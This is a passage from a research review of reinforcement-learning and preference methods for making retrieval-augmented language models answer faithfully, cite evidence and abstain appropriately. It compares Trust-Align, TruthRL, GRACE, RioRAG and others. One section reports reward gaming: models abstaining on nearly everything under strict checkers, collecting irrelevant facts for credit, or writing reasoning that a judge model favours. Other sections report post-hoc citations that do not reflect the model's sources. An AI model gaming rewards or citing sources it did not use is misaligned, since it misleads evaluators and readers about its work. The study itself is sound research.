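Only one of the four ordinary models, Qwen3-8B, learned to refuse a sensible share of questions, which their average does not show. LLaMA-3.1-8B answered only 1% to 4% of the questions when prompted, but after Ground-GRPO it answered every question in all three datasets. Its F1_GR was therefore exactly what a model gets by never refusing, and so was Gemma-2-9b's. Qwen3-4B answered at least 98% of the questions in every dataset, and its Trust-Score on ASQA fell from 58.19 to 55.53.

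The first stage may be part of the reason. It has no unanswerable questions, so a refusal never earns more than a correct answer there. Once a model has stopped refusing, the second stage has no refusals to reward. But this can't be the whole explanation, because using both stages gave a higher Trust-Score than the second stage alone in seven of nine comparisons, by 6.8 points on average. Reasoning models may still refuse occasionally after the first stage, which would give the second stage some refusals to reward.

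### The same models with Trust-Align

Sim and colleagues also trained the four ordinary models on Trust-Align's data, first by imitation (SFT) and then with DPO, and tried adding Ground-GRPO to the results. These are the average Trust-Scores:

| Training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-GRPO | 58.8 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| SFT | 67.0 | 57.8 | 42.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.6 | 57.4 | 45.1 |
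| SFT, then Ground-GRPO | 66.3 | 48.1 | 46.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then Ground-GRPO | 65.2 | 50.2 | 49.3 |

Ground-GRPO alone did worst, mainly because three of the four models stopped refusing to answer. It also used only about 3,000 training questions, compared with Trust-Align's 27,000 examples, whose good answers GPT-4 had helped to write. But Qwen3-8B scored 54.74 on ELI5 with Ground-GRPO alone, the highest ELI5 score in the comparison, and 40.81 with SFT and DPO.

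Adding Ground-GRPO to a model already trained on Trust-Align raised ELI5 scores by about 4 points and lowered QAMPARI scores by 7 to 10. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward makes models list only one or two answers they are sure of, and that exact matching penalizes small differences in wording. The models may also have lost points on QAMPARI by answering more unanswerable questions, which lowers both F1_GR and F1_AC. In their results, all eight models answered more QAMPARI questions after Ground-GRPO, 48% on average compared with 32% before, although only 29.5% are answerable.

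Imitation training (SFT) has to come before reward training (Ground-GRPO). Reversing the order lowered scores by about 15 points on average, and the resulting models often did worse than models trained by imitation alone. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 58.08 on QAMPARI after SFT alone, but 28.61 when SFT followed Ground-GRPO.

In the same experiment, DPO beat imitation in only 6 of 12 cases, compared with 26 of 27 in Song and colleagues' results. Nearly all of DPO's average gain in the 12 cases was on ELI5. Preference pairs and GRPO may both add little on short factual questions once a model has learned from good examples.

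### When is it better to abstain?

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares this with a binary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

Suppose the model writes just two responses to a question, and one is an abstention and the other an error.

- With the binary reward, both get −1. The mean is −1 and neither response differs from it, so both advantages are 0. The model learns nothing about which was preferable.
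- With the three-way reward, the abstention gets 0 and the error −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention's advantage is (0 + 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and the error's is (−1 + 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. Training makes abstaining more likely on this question.

The same reward can also discourage abstaining. If the group has two correct answers and one abstention, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the abstention's advantage is −1.41. An abstention's advantage is positive when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, and negative when it has fewer. A model with a probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of 2*p* − 1 by answering, so it should answer if *p* is above 50%.

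Changing the reward for abstaining moves this threshold. It falls to 25% with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining and rises to 75% with a reward of 0.5. The trained models abstained more and gave fewer wrong answers as the reward increased. With the penalty, they abstained on 15% of questions and their rate of wrong answers was 27%. These rates were 24% and 19% with neither penalty nor reward, and 34% and 16% with the reward.

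The main test is CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages for each. These are the percentages for Llama3.1-8B with retrieval, where "truthfulness" is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| DPO | 50.5 | 43.7 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Iterative DPO, best round | 57.5 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 28.0 |
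| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, and the model still answered more questions correctly than before training. The binary reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention.

Ordinary DPO hardly helped. To build its pairs, Wei and colleagues had the model answer each question 256 times. If it was never right, they paired "I don't know" as the better response with a wrong answer as the worse one. For all other questions, they paired a correct answer with a wrong one. These pairs contain less information than the three-way reward because no pair ranks a correct answer above abstaining, or abstaining above a wrong answer to a question the model sometimes gets right. Some of GRPO's advantage could therefore come from its reward rather than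 its training algorithm.

Results from iterative DPO, which builds new pairs from the latest model after each round, suggest that fresh answers matter too. By the third round, it had closed about 70% of the truthfulness gap between ordinary DPO and GRPO, and it gave slightly more correct answers than GRPO. In the fourth round, its truthfulness score fell back to 19.0. GRPO is still the better method here, but keeping DPO's data up to date removes much of its disadvantage.

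The truthfulness score also suits GRPO's reward, since both give +1, 0 and −1 for the same outcomes. If abstaining counted as half a correct answer, the model that was given 0.5 for abstaining during training would score higher, at about 51.6 to 49.2.

A more serious limitation is that truthful answers are not necessarily faithful. The prompt in *TruthRL* lets the model use the references or its own knowledge and doesn't ask for citations, and the judge checks only whether the answer is correct. In one example, the model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. It noted that none of its documents mentioned a win and concluded that the answer was 0. The judge accepted this because she has never won it. But the documents didn't rule out a win, so a strictly faithful model would have refused to answer.

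### Making the model quote its evidence

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for finding the evidence as well as for answering. The model must first declare whether the documents are sufficient. If they are, it copies out the supporting sentences and then answers. Otherwise, it may answer from its own knowledge, with the answer clearly labelled as such.

The reward builds up in steps, and a failure at one step ends the scoring:

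1. A response in the right format earns 0.5.
2. If it also judges correctly whether the documents are sufficient, it earns another 1 point.
3. If the documents are sufficient and the model judged them so, it earns more according to how closely its quoted evidence and its answer overlap with the reference versions.

An answer from the model's own knowledge gets no extra reward even if it is correct, so training does not encourage the model to rely on memory.

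To make the training questions, Zhao and colleagues retrieved passages in five ways, ranging from a perfect search to a random one. They then made sure the evidence was present in about half the examples and removed it from the rest. This resembles Trust-Align's recombined inputs.

The method was tested on questions about scientific papers (QASPER) and questions that combine facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA). The results below are the percentage of Qwen3-4B's responses that a judge model accepted. ARENA is an earlier method that also uses reinforcement learning.

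| | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Imitation | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Trust-Align (DPO) | 36.8 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |

GRACE best balances answering and refusing. Trust-Align made the model refuse nearly all of the HotpotQA questions it could have answered. ARENA made the model answer too often, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a reward that doesn't allow for missing evidence. The model can earn points only by answering, so it makes up an answer when the documents don't contain one.

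The comparison puts Trust-Align at a disadvantage, however, because GRACE trained on questions from QASPER and HotpotQA, while Trust-Align's pairs come from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. The result is better evidence of how badly Trust-Align can transfer than of how rewards and preference pairs compare in general. Zhao and colleagues also stress that GRACE needs only about a tenth as many annotated examples, but its annotations are more demanding because they mark the exact sentences that support each answer.

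Prompting did surprisingly well, scoring 72.5% on QASPER and 77.8% on HotpotQA across all questions, compared with 74.4% and 81.2% for GRACE. With Llama3.1-8B, GRACE scored 70.8% on HotpotQA, slightly below imitation's 72.4%. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

### Scoring long answers without a reference

ELI5's gold claims come from a single Reddit reply, which a good answer need not resemble. RioRAG, from Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, takes its reference facts from the retrieved documents instead. It works in three steps:

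1. A model extracts short factual statements, or "nuggets", from each document.
2. It merges duplicates into one checklist for the question.
3. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers.

The training data was 10,000 ELI5 questions without their Reddit answers, each with web pages retrieved for it.

A model could score well by copying out everything it had retrieved. Wang and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for answers above a length limit *l*₀. If the answer has length *l* and covers a share *s* of the checklist, its reward is

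*r* = *s* × exp( −*k* ((*l* − *l*₀) ÷ τ)^*m* )

where *k*, τ and *m* control how quickly the reward falls. The penalty ignores the reasoning before the answer, so the model can think for as long as it likes.

Wang and colleagues trained the same model with DPO for comparison. On LongFact, a test of detailed factual answers, the share of expected facts was 49.6% with a plain prompt, 62.8% after DPO and 72.8% with RioRAG. On RAGChecker, a collection of ten question sets, the faithfulness scores were 45.3%, 53.1% and 58.2% in the same order, and the hallucination rates were 37.0%, 27.8% and 20.9%.

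Faithfulness improved even though the reward doesn't directly penalize unsupported claims. The length limit probably helps, since a made-up sentence takes up space that a checklist fact could have used. But in an answer below the limit, a made-up sentence doesn't lower the reward. The reward also doesn't account for refusals, so RioRAG gives little reason to expect better behavior when the documents lack an answer.

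### Rewards for search agents

An agent that runs its own searches can make mistakes before it writes an answer. For example, to answer the invented question "How tall is the lighthouse in the town where the designer of Marrow Bridge was born?", the agent should identify the designer, find the town and then look up the lighthouse. If the reward depends only on whether the height is correct, an agent that guesses the town correctly gets the same reward as one that checks every step.

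Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, add a reward for the intermediate steps. Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts, such as "this person designed Marrow Bridge" and "this person was born in this town". A judge model then counts how many of these facts the agent established. A fact counts only if the final response names the people or places involved, the cited web pages support it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported facts. The complete reward, called C-GRPO, is

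*R* = 0.7 × *O* + 0.3 × *O* × *F*

where *O* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *F* is the share of facts established, divided by the highest share in the group. A correct answer with no evidence earns 0.7, a correct answer with the best evidence in the group earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

The table shows the percentage of questions a four-billion-parameter model answered correctly on four tests of difficult web searches. The bottom two rows show results for altered versions of the reward.

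| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| C-GRPO, facts needn't connect to the answer | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| C-GRPO, wrong answers also earn credit for facts | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model worse on two of the tests than it had been before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that it had learned to answer from the last few steps of a question without checking the rest. They also compared versions of their larger model on BrowseComp questions that all of them could answer. Each question contained about ten facts, of which the model established an average of 4.5 after imitation, 4.0 after ordinary GRPO and 5.2 after C-GRPO. Even after C-GRPO,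 the model left about half of the facts unproved.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward faithful reasoning instead of citations. They started from Search-R1, an agent that had learned from a reward for exactly correct answers. They measured whether its reasoning after each search was consistent with the retrieved text and made use of it, and whether its final answer appeared in its last piece of reasoning. Their method, VERITAS, adds these measures to the reward with small weights, 0.05 for the first and 0.02 for the second, compared with 1 for a correct answer. It uses PPO, the older algorithm, rather than GRPO. These are averages over seven sets of questions:

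| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Reasoning follows the retrieved text (%) | Answer appears in the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Correct answer and format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Correct answer and use of retrieved text | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |

Rewarding the use of retrieved text made the reasoning more faithful. It also raised accuracy slightly, and three further runs gave similar results.

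A reward for good format raised accuracy very slightly but badly damaged the agent's reasoning, which the share of correct answers doesn't measure. After a search, the agent often went straight to its next query without discussing the results.

Sim and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in Ground-GRPO. One model, when asked who has scored the most goals in world football, concluded in its reasoning that it was Josef Bican, with 805, but then apologized that it couldn't find an answer. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that supports the model's final decision, which raised the share of consistent responses by 8 points on average but lowered Trust-Score by 1.2.

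### How can a model exploit the rewards?

Reward gaming happens when training raises a model's reward without producing the behavior the designers wanted. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because the model tries many answers and training reinforces whatever scores well. Preference pairs are less exposed to this problem because the program never scores the model's new answers. DPO can still teach the model mistakes that are in the labels, but it can't reinforce new ways of exploiting the scoring that the model finds during training.

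A checker that is too strict can make a model useless. Wei and colleagues normally had a language model judge whether answers were correct. When they used fixed rules instead, the trained model answered only 3.6% of questions, all incorrectly, and abstained from the rest. Such rules tend to reject correct answers with unexpected wording. For example, a word-for-word comparison would not match "0" with "Lizzo has never won". If a model loses a point for nearly every answer it gives, it scores best by abstaining.

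Without the 0.5-point deduction for bad citations, Ground-GRPO's models answered nearly every question. Qwen3-8B's F1_GR on QAMPARI fell from 67.96 to 22.78, the score a model gets if it never refuses. The cause isn't obvious, since the deduction applies only to answerable questions. But changing one part of a reward can evidently affect behavior that a different part is supposed to control.

A model may also learn to give good answers with poor evidence. Zhao and colleagues tried giving credit for quoted evidence and answers only when they matched the reference exactly. The answers were as good as before, with 92.6% accepted compared with 91.6%, but the overlap between the model's quotations and the real evidence dropped from 70.4% to 21.8%. Exact quotations were presumably too rare for the model to learn much from, so training improved its answers but not its quotations. Partial credit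 for nearly correct quotations prevented the drop.

Partial credit can cause problems. In C-GRPO, an agent could collect facts that fit parts of the question but were unrelated to the answer, so Zhang and colleagues require the facts to connect to it. They also count at most 20 cited pages, so that the agent can't improve its chances by citing every page it has opened. Giving credit for facts when the final answer was wrong did the most harm. In a group with few correct answers, a well-documented wrong answer could get a positive advantage, and training then made that answer more likely.

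It can be hard to tell whether a model has improved or has learned to game its reward. Zhou and colleagues introduce their faithfulness reward only after the first pass through the training data, and then increase it gradually. Using it from the start raised the share of reasoning that followed the retrieved text from 69.7% to 76.6%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 44.7% to 43.3%, which they call reward hacking. Yet Search-R1, which had no faithfulness reward, did no better than 43.3%, so an operator who cares about faithful reasoning might prefer the version that used the reward from the start. However, the same model scored faithfulness in both training and evaluation, so the agent may have used its documents better, or it may have learned to write reasoning that this model scores highly.

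## Do higher scores show that the model used its documents?

A high citation score means that the cited passages support the model's statements, according to an entailment model. It doesn't show that the model took the statements from those passages, because a model can write a fact it learned in training and then cite whichever passage supports it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. In one example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and Document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites Document 1 may have read the answer there or remembered it, and no score based on the output alone can distinguish the two. An entailment model would reject the citation only if the model had cited Document 2, which it might do because the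 word "Berlin" appears there.

For a citation to reflect real use, in their definition, the model must have retrieved the document, the document must support the statement, and it must have causally affected the statement. Citation scores test only for support. Causal influence is much harder to test, so Wallat and colleagues propose two things that should be true if it exists:

- If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should write something different or arrive at the same statement in another way, such as from memory.
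- If somebody adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

### Can a few words move a citation?

Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They had the model answer real search queries from five Wikipedia passages. They then added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase contains no facts about penguins, so it gives the model no good reason to cite that passage.

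The model repeated its original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Command R+ may be especially prone to this because its standard procedure is to write the answer first without citations and then again with them.

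In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

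They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct answers. These are the percentages of citations that moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage:

| | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
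| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia and the last uses other web pages. None of the agents did clearly better than the original model, and R-Search did slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement is possible. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they were trained to run their own searches.

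The rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but both the models and the counting methods differ. Khan and Bhuyan included cases where the model didn't repeat its statement, and they counted a citation only if it was attached to the matching sentence. They also checked what happens without the added words, which matters when the model has already cited the passage for something else. The model cites such passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words, but 100% of the time without them. Counting only citations attached to the matching sentence gives 11% to 20%.

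Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test measures how easily added words can shift a citation. The model may have read the Ledger article, used it, and then been distracted by the added words. A model that answers from memory but is good at finding a passage that really supports its answer would pass every time. Another difficulty, which Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, is that the altered passage does contain the model's words, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instructions.

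They suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows the added words. That might help, but they always put the words at the end of the passage, so a model could learn to ignore words added there without relying any more on the right passage.

Neither study tested models trained on preference pairs. The best evidence for those models comes from the first condition, changing the document. If a passage contains a false answer and the model repeats it, the answer almost certainly came from the passage. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on NQ-Swap in *REFO*. Trust-Align raised the share of answers that followed the altered passage by only 2 points for Llama-3-8B and 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, while Context-DPO raised it by about 9 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen.

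Trust-Align's large gains in citation scores therefore came with little change in how often the models followed a passage that contradicted their memory. But the test counts a refusal as a failure, and Trust-Align trains models to refuse. On the ConFiQA questions where every fact is altered, the Trust-Align version of Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 0.15% of the time, against 33.7% for the original. Refusals probably explain more of that drop than reliance on memory does.

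### What happens inside the model?

Researchers can also look for signs of document use inside the model. Much of this research concerns attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on as it writes the next one. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, a 2024 paper, identified a small group of "retrieval heads" that copy information from the prompt into the answer. A head's score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copies. A head counts as copying a token if it gives its strongest attention to the same token in the source text.

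Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, switched off retrieval heads and measured the share of statements in long answers that the documents still supported. With 100 of these heads off, the share fell from 80.1% to 35.6% for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 86.4% to 51.5% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Switching off other heads at random had no significant effect.

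This is good evidence that models use their documents. If they mostly wrote from memory and the documents happened to agree, disabling the copying heads should have mattered much less. But the evidence applies to answers as a whole, and doesn't show that a particular statement came from the passage cited for it. The method for finding these heads also detects only exact copying, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it may therefore miss heads that help the model paraphrase.

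The answers written with the heads switched off contained a similar mix of errors to the models' ordinary unfaithful answers, so Huang and colleagues used them as the worse answers in preference pairs. DPO on these pairs increased the share of supported statements in nine of ten comparisons with imitation alone, by an average of about 4 points for a 7B model and 5 for a 13B one. Because the worse answers come from a model that can't read its documents properly, this training targets document use more directly than Trust-Align's does.

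The evidence about citations is less reassuring. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one place at a time, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

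One important influence on the citation was the model's internal representation of the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but this representation differs if the word has already appeared in the document. Changing it could restore or remove the citation. Van Dort and Heuss had expected the representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be among the most decisive influences if the citation reflected where the answer came from, but it wasn't. The model seemed to rely heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same thing.

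They could also change the citations without much effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening a set of them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. This suggests that answering and citing are at least partly separate processes. However, they studied one model with one document at a time and didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than the results suggest.

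Other research suggests that an answer's source may be identifiable from inside the model. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found differences between the internal pathways that models use for memory and for supplied text. A few attention heads in the supplied-text pathway indicate the source of the answer, even when nobody asks for a citation. These results are for answers copied from a text, which are the easiest to trace.

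Answering from memory and answering from documents may not be clear alternatives. *FACTUM* (2026) found that in long answers, strong activity in the feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored knowledge, helped models cite correctly. A model may well need some of its stored knowledge to understand a passage.

Wang and colleagues measured attention before and after training for faithfulness. Their method uses repeated rounds of DPO, first with pairs like SSFO's, and then with the current model's answers preferred to those of its previous version. They calculated a "lookback ratio" for each new token:

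Lookback ratio = attention to the documents ÷ (attention to the documents + attention to the answer so far)

In one example, where the passage contained the false claim that a television season had 775 episodes, the ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.75 after training. The average ratio on NQ-Swap also rose.

Attention alone is weak evidence that a model used its documents to answer, since it would also have to attend to them to find a citation for a remembered answer. The result here is more convincing because Llama-3-8B also followed the altered passages more often, 90.1% of the time compared with 73.5% before. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight in the loss to answers with high attention to the documents, the NQ-Swap score rose for Qwen and Mistral but fell for Llama.

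### How much do models answer from memory?

Song and colleagues tried to measure the use of memory from the answers alone. Their first measure, S_param, counts gold claims that a model gives on questions its documents can't answer. The second takes the wrong answers on QAMPARI and finds the share that appear nowhere in the documents. All the prompted models in this table had the refusal prompt:

| | S_param, ASQA | S_param, QAMPARI | S_param, ELI5 | Wrong QAMPARI answers absent from documents (%) |
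|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 9.74 | 11.45 | 7.89 | 14.96 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 12.71 | 13.05 | 9.05 | 10.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 12.99 | 12.55 | 1.76 | 27.82 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, prompted | 1.79 | 16.92 | 0 | 15.59 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, Trust-Align | 8.65 | 8.97 | 7.26 | 4.37 |

The trained LLaMA-3-8b does better than GPT-4 on both measures. Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 relies more on memory, but the difference in S_param mostly reflects how often each model refuses.

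The measure appears to add up the scores on unanswerable questions and divide by the number of questions the model answered. For example, the prompted LLaMA-3-8b answered 14 ASQA questions, one of them unanswerable. If it gave a quarter of the gold claims for that one, its S_param would be 0.25 ÷ 14, or 1.79%, which matches the reported figure. On this reading, a model can lower its score by refusing more unanswerable questions. Unanswerable questions made up 29% of those GPT-4 answered and 22% of those the trained model answered. On the unanswerable questions alone, GPT-4 would average about 44% and the trained model about 39%, a fairly small difference.

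S_param also misses the cases that matter most for citations. If the answer is in both the model's memory and the documents, as with Berlin, S_param doesn't count it as remembered, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 answered 583 answerable ASQA questions, and S_param doesn't show where those answers came from. S_param also leaves out false memories, since it counts only claims in the reference answer. Claude's low score on ELI5 may just mean that it gave few of the expected claims.

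The second measure includes errors, but only on answerable questions, so it leaves out the unanswerable ones, where a model has most reason to fall back on memory. It also matches words exactly, so a name spelled differently from the documents would count as absent. If a wrong answer appears in the documents, the model may have misread them or remembered something that happens to be there. The cause is therefore unknown for about 89% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 96% of the trained model's. The trained model does seem to invent fewer names that its documents don't contain, which is useful, but this doesn't measure how often it reads its answers from them.

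### One judge for training and testing

TRUE's verdicts determined which citations the better answers in Trust-Align should have, and TRUE also scored the trained models' citations.

Song and colleagues argue that using the same entailment model throughout avoids inconsistent evaluation. But a trained model can learn the entailment model's mistakes, as with the answerability labels. Suppose TRUE tends to accept any passage that mentions the right person and date, even if it connects them wrongly. The training data would then include bad citations as good examples, the model would learn to produce them, and TRUE would score them as correct. A prompted model isn't trained on these examples. Relabelling the questions by word matching doesn't test for this problem, because TRUE still scores the citations.

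Gao and colleagues' best-of-four experiment, which also used TRUE both to choose answers and to score them, gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. TRUE's scores overstated the gain in citation recall by about 1 to 4 points. A bias of that size couldn't explain most of the 27 points that LLaMA-3-8b gained in F1_GC on ASQA over the default prompt, but it could explain much of DPO's average advantage of 4.8 points over imitation. However, imitation training also uses TRUE's labels, so some of the bias may cancel out.

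Huang and colleagues' results suggest that training can produce real gains in support. They created unfaithful examples by switching off retrieval heads and scored the results with MiniCheck, a different entailment model. People also rated 200 answers from several systems. They judged 87.5% of the trained 13B model's answers fully supported, compared with 76.8% for the same model after imitation alone and 86.5% for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues trained the model on answers labeled faithful or unfaithful, rather than with DPO.

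Human checks generally support the automatic scores, but the scores can still be wrong. In ALCE, people agreed with about four in five of TRUE's citation judgements. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) compared a newer judge, Qwen3-80B, with human annotators on 200 statements. Agreement on citation F1 was 81.0%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.706 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators were the researchers themselves, but they did not see the judge's verdicts.

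An agreement rate can't establish the paper's claim that the judge is unbiased. If most of the disagreements were citations that the judge accepted and people rejected, all the scores would be too high. Agreement on ordinary answers also doesn't guarantee agreement on answers from a model trained with that judge's labels.

Some disagreement comes from how to treat partial support. ALCE counts it as no support, while *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) gives it a separate grade. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that automatic judges disagree about citation support, and argues that a majority vote among them must still be checked against human labels.

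All these checks ask people whether a passage supports a statement. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the model had used the passage.

### Does it matter where the answer came from?

Someone who checks sources may not care how the model arrived at its answer. If the model writes that the Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1887 and cites the town history, the reader can find the date there. The citation is just as useful if the model remembered the date first. People, too, often write down something they know and then look for a reference. Rashkin and colleagues' test, whether a reader would agree that "According to P, s", also doesn't depend on how the statement arose.

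I think this reply is right, and it's a good reason to keep measuring support, but it depends on readers checking the sources. Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which explanations, even misleading ones, made people trust AI output more. Many readers will take a citation as a sign that the model consulted the source, particularly in medicine or law, where the source may be hard to understand.

Checking a citation also doesn't show which passages the model left out. Suppose one of five passages agrees with what the model learned in training and two contradict it. A model that starts from what it learned in training may cite only the passage that agrees. The citation is accurate, but the reader doesn't learn that the sources conflict.

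In legal work, a reader may need to know what a conclusion depends on. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes cases where a model cites a real authority accurately but would have reached the same verdict without it. Such a citation could easily mislead a lawyer who wants to know whether a later ruling undermines the advice.

Where an answer comes from also matters when documents change. Suppose the lighthouse leaflet correctly gives the height as 34 metres, and the model gives that figure and cites the leaflet. The town then adds a lantern room, and the next edition gives 36 metres. A model that had been reading the leaflet would change its answer, but one that had been relying on memory might still write 34, and the operator could not have predicted this from its earlier citation scores.

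## Do the gains hold for new questions, bad documents and stronger models?

Song and colleagues trained their models on questions from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, then tested them mainly on other questions from the same datasets. In ordinary use, a model will get questions from outside those datasets, and some of its documents will be wrong or out of date. Its operator could switch to a newer model, which might not need the extra training.

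### New questions

Song and colleagues tested performance on unfamiliar questions with ExpertQA, which collects questions from specialists in various fields. The five retrieved passages support an answer to 682 of its 2,169 questions (31%). The rest of the set-up, including the refusal prompt and scoring with TRUE, matches the main tests. As with ELI5, each question's reference is three short claims, so some of the "unanswerable" labels are probably wrong.

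All nine trained models had higher Trust-Scores than the same models prompted with worked examples, and the average rose from 31.6 to 49.6. Part of that margin again comes from prompted models that refused nearly everything, so Qwen-2.5-7b, which didn't, is a fairer case. Its score rose from 44.90 to 52.48. That gain of 7.6 points is within the range of 5.4 to 8.5 on the three familiar datasets, so for this model the benefit seems to have carried over almost in full.

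The comparison with larger models is closer:

| | Answered (%) | F1_AC | F1_GR | F1_GC | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8b, prompted | 0.65 | 2.82 | 42.50 | 69.46 | 38.26 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, Trust-Align | 16.41 | 27.36 | 67.07 | 70.11 | 54.85 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 59.47 | 36.65 | 56.39 | 63.93 | 52.32 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 72.20 | 41.32 | 52.91 | 69.83 | 54.69 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 66.07 | 42.62 | 64.40 | 54.61 | 53.88 |
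| GPT-4o, imitation | 36.84 | 28.85 | 71.68 | 61.98 | 54.17 |

(The GPT-4o Trust-Scores are averages of the three components, because the printed totals again don't match them.)

The trained LLaMA-3-8b and GPT-4 have almost the same Trust-Score but behave very differently. Their answered ratios and F1_GR scores can be turned back into numbers of questions:

| | Answerable, answered | Answerable, refused | Unanswerable, answered | Unanswerable, refused |
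|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8b, Trust-Align | 259 | 423 | 97 | 1,390 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 614 | 68 | 952 | 535 |

When answering answerable questions, GPT-4 also gave more of the available claims, about 76% compared with about 55% for the trained model. Overall, GPT-4 reported more than three times as much of the documents' content as the trained model. However, 61% of the questions GPT-4 answered were ones it should have refused, compared with 27% for the trained model.

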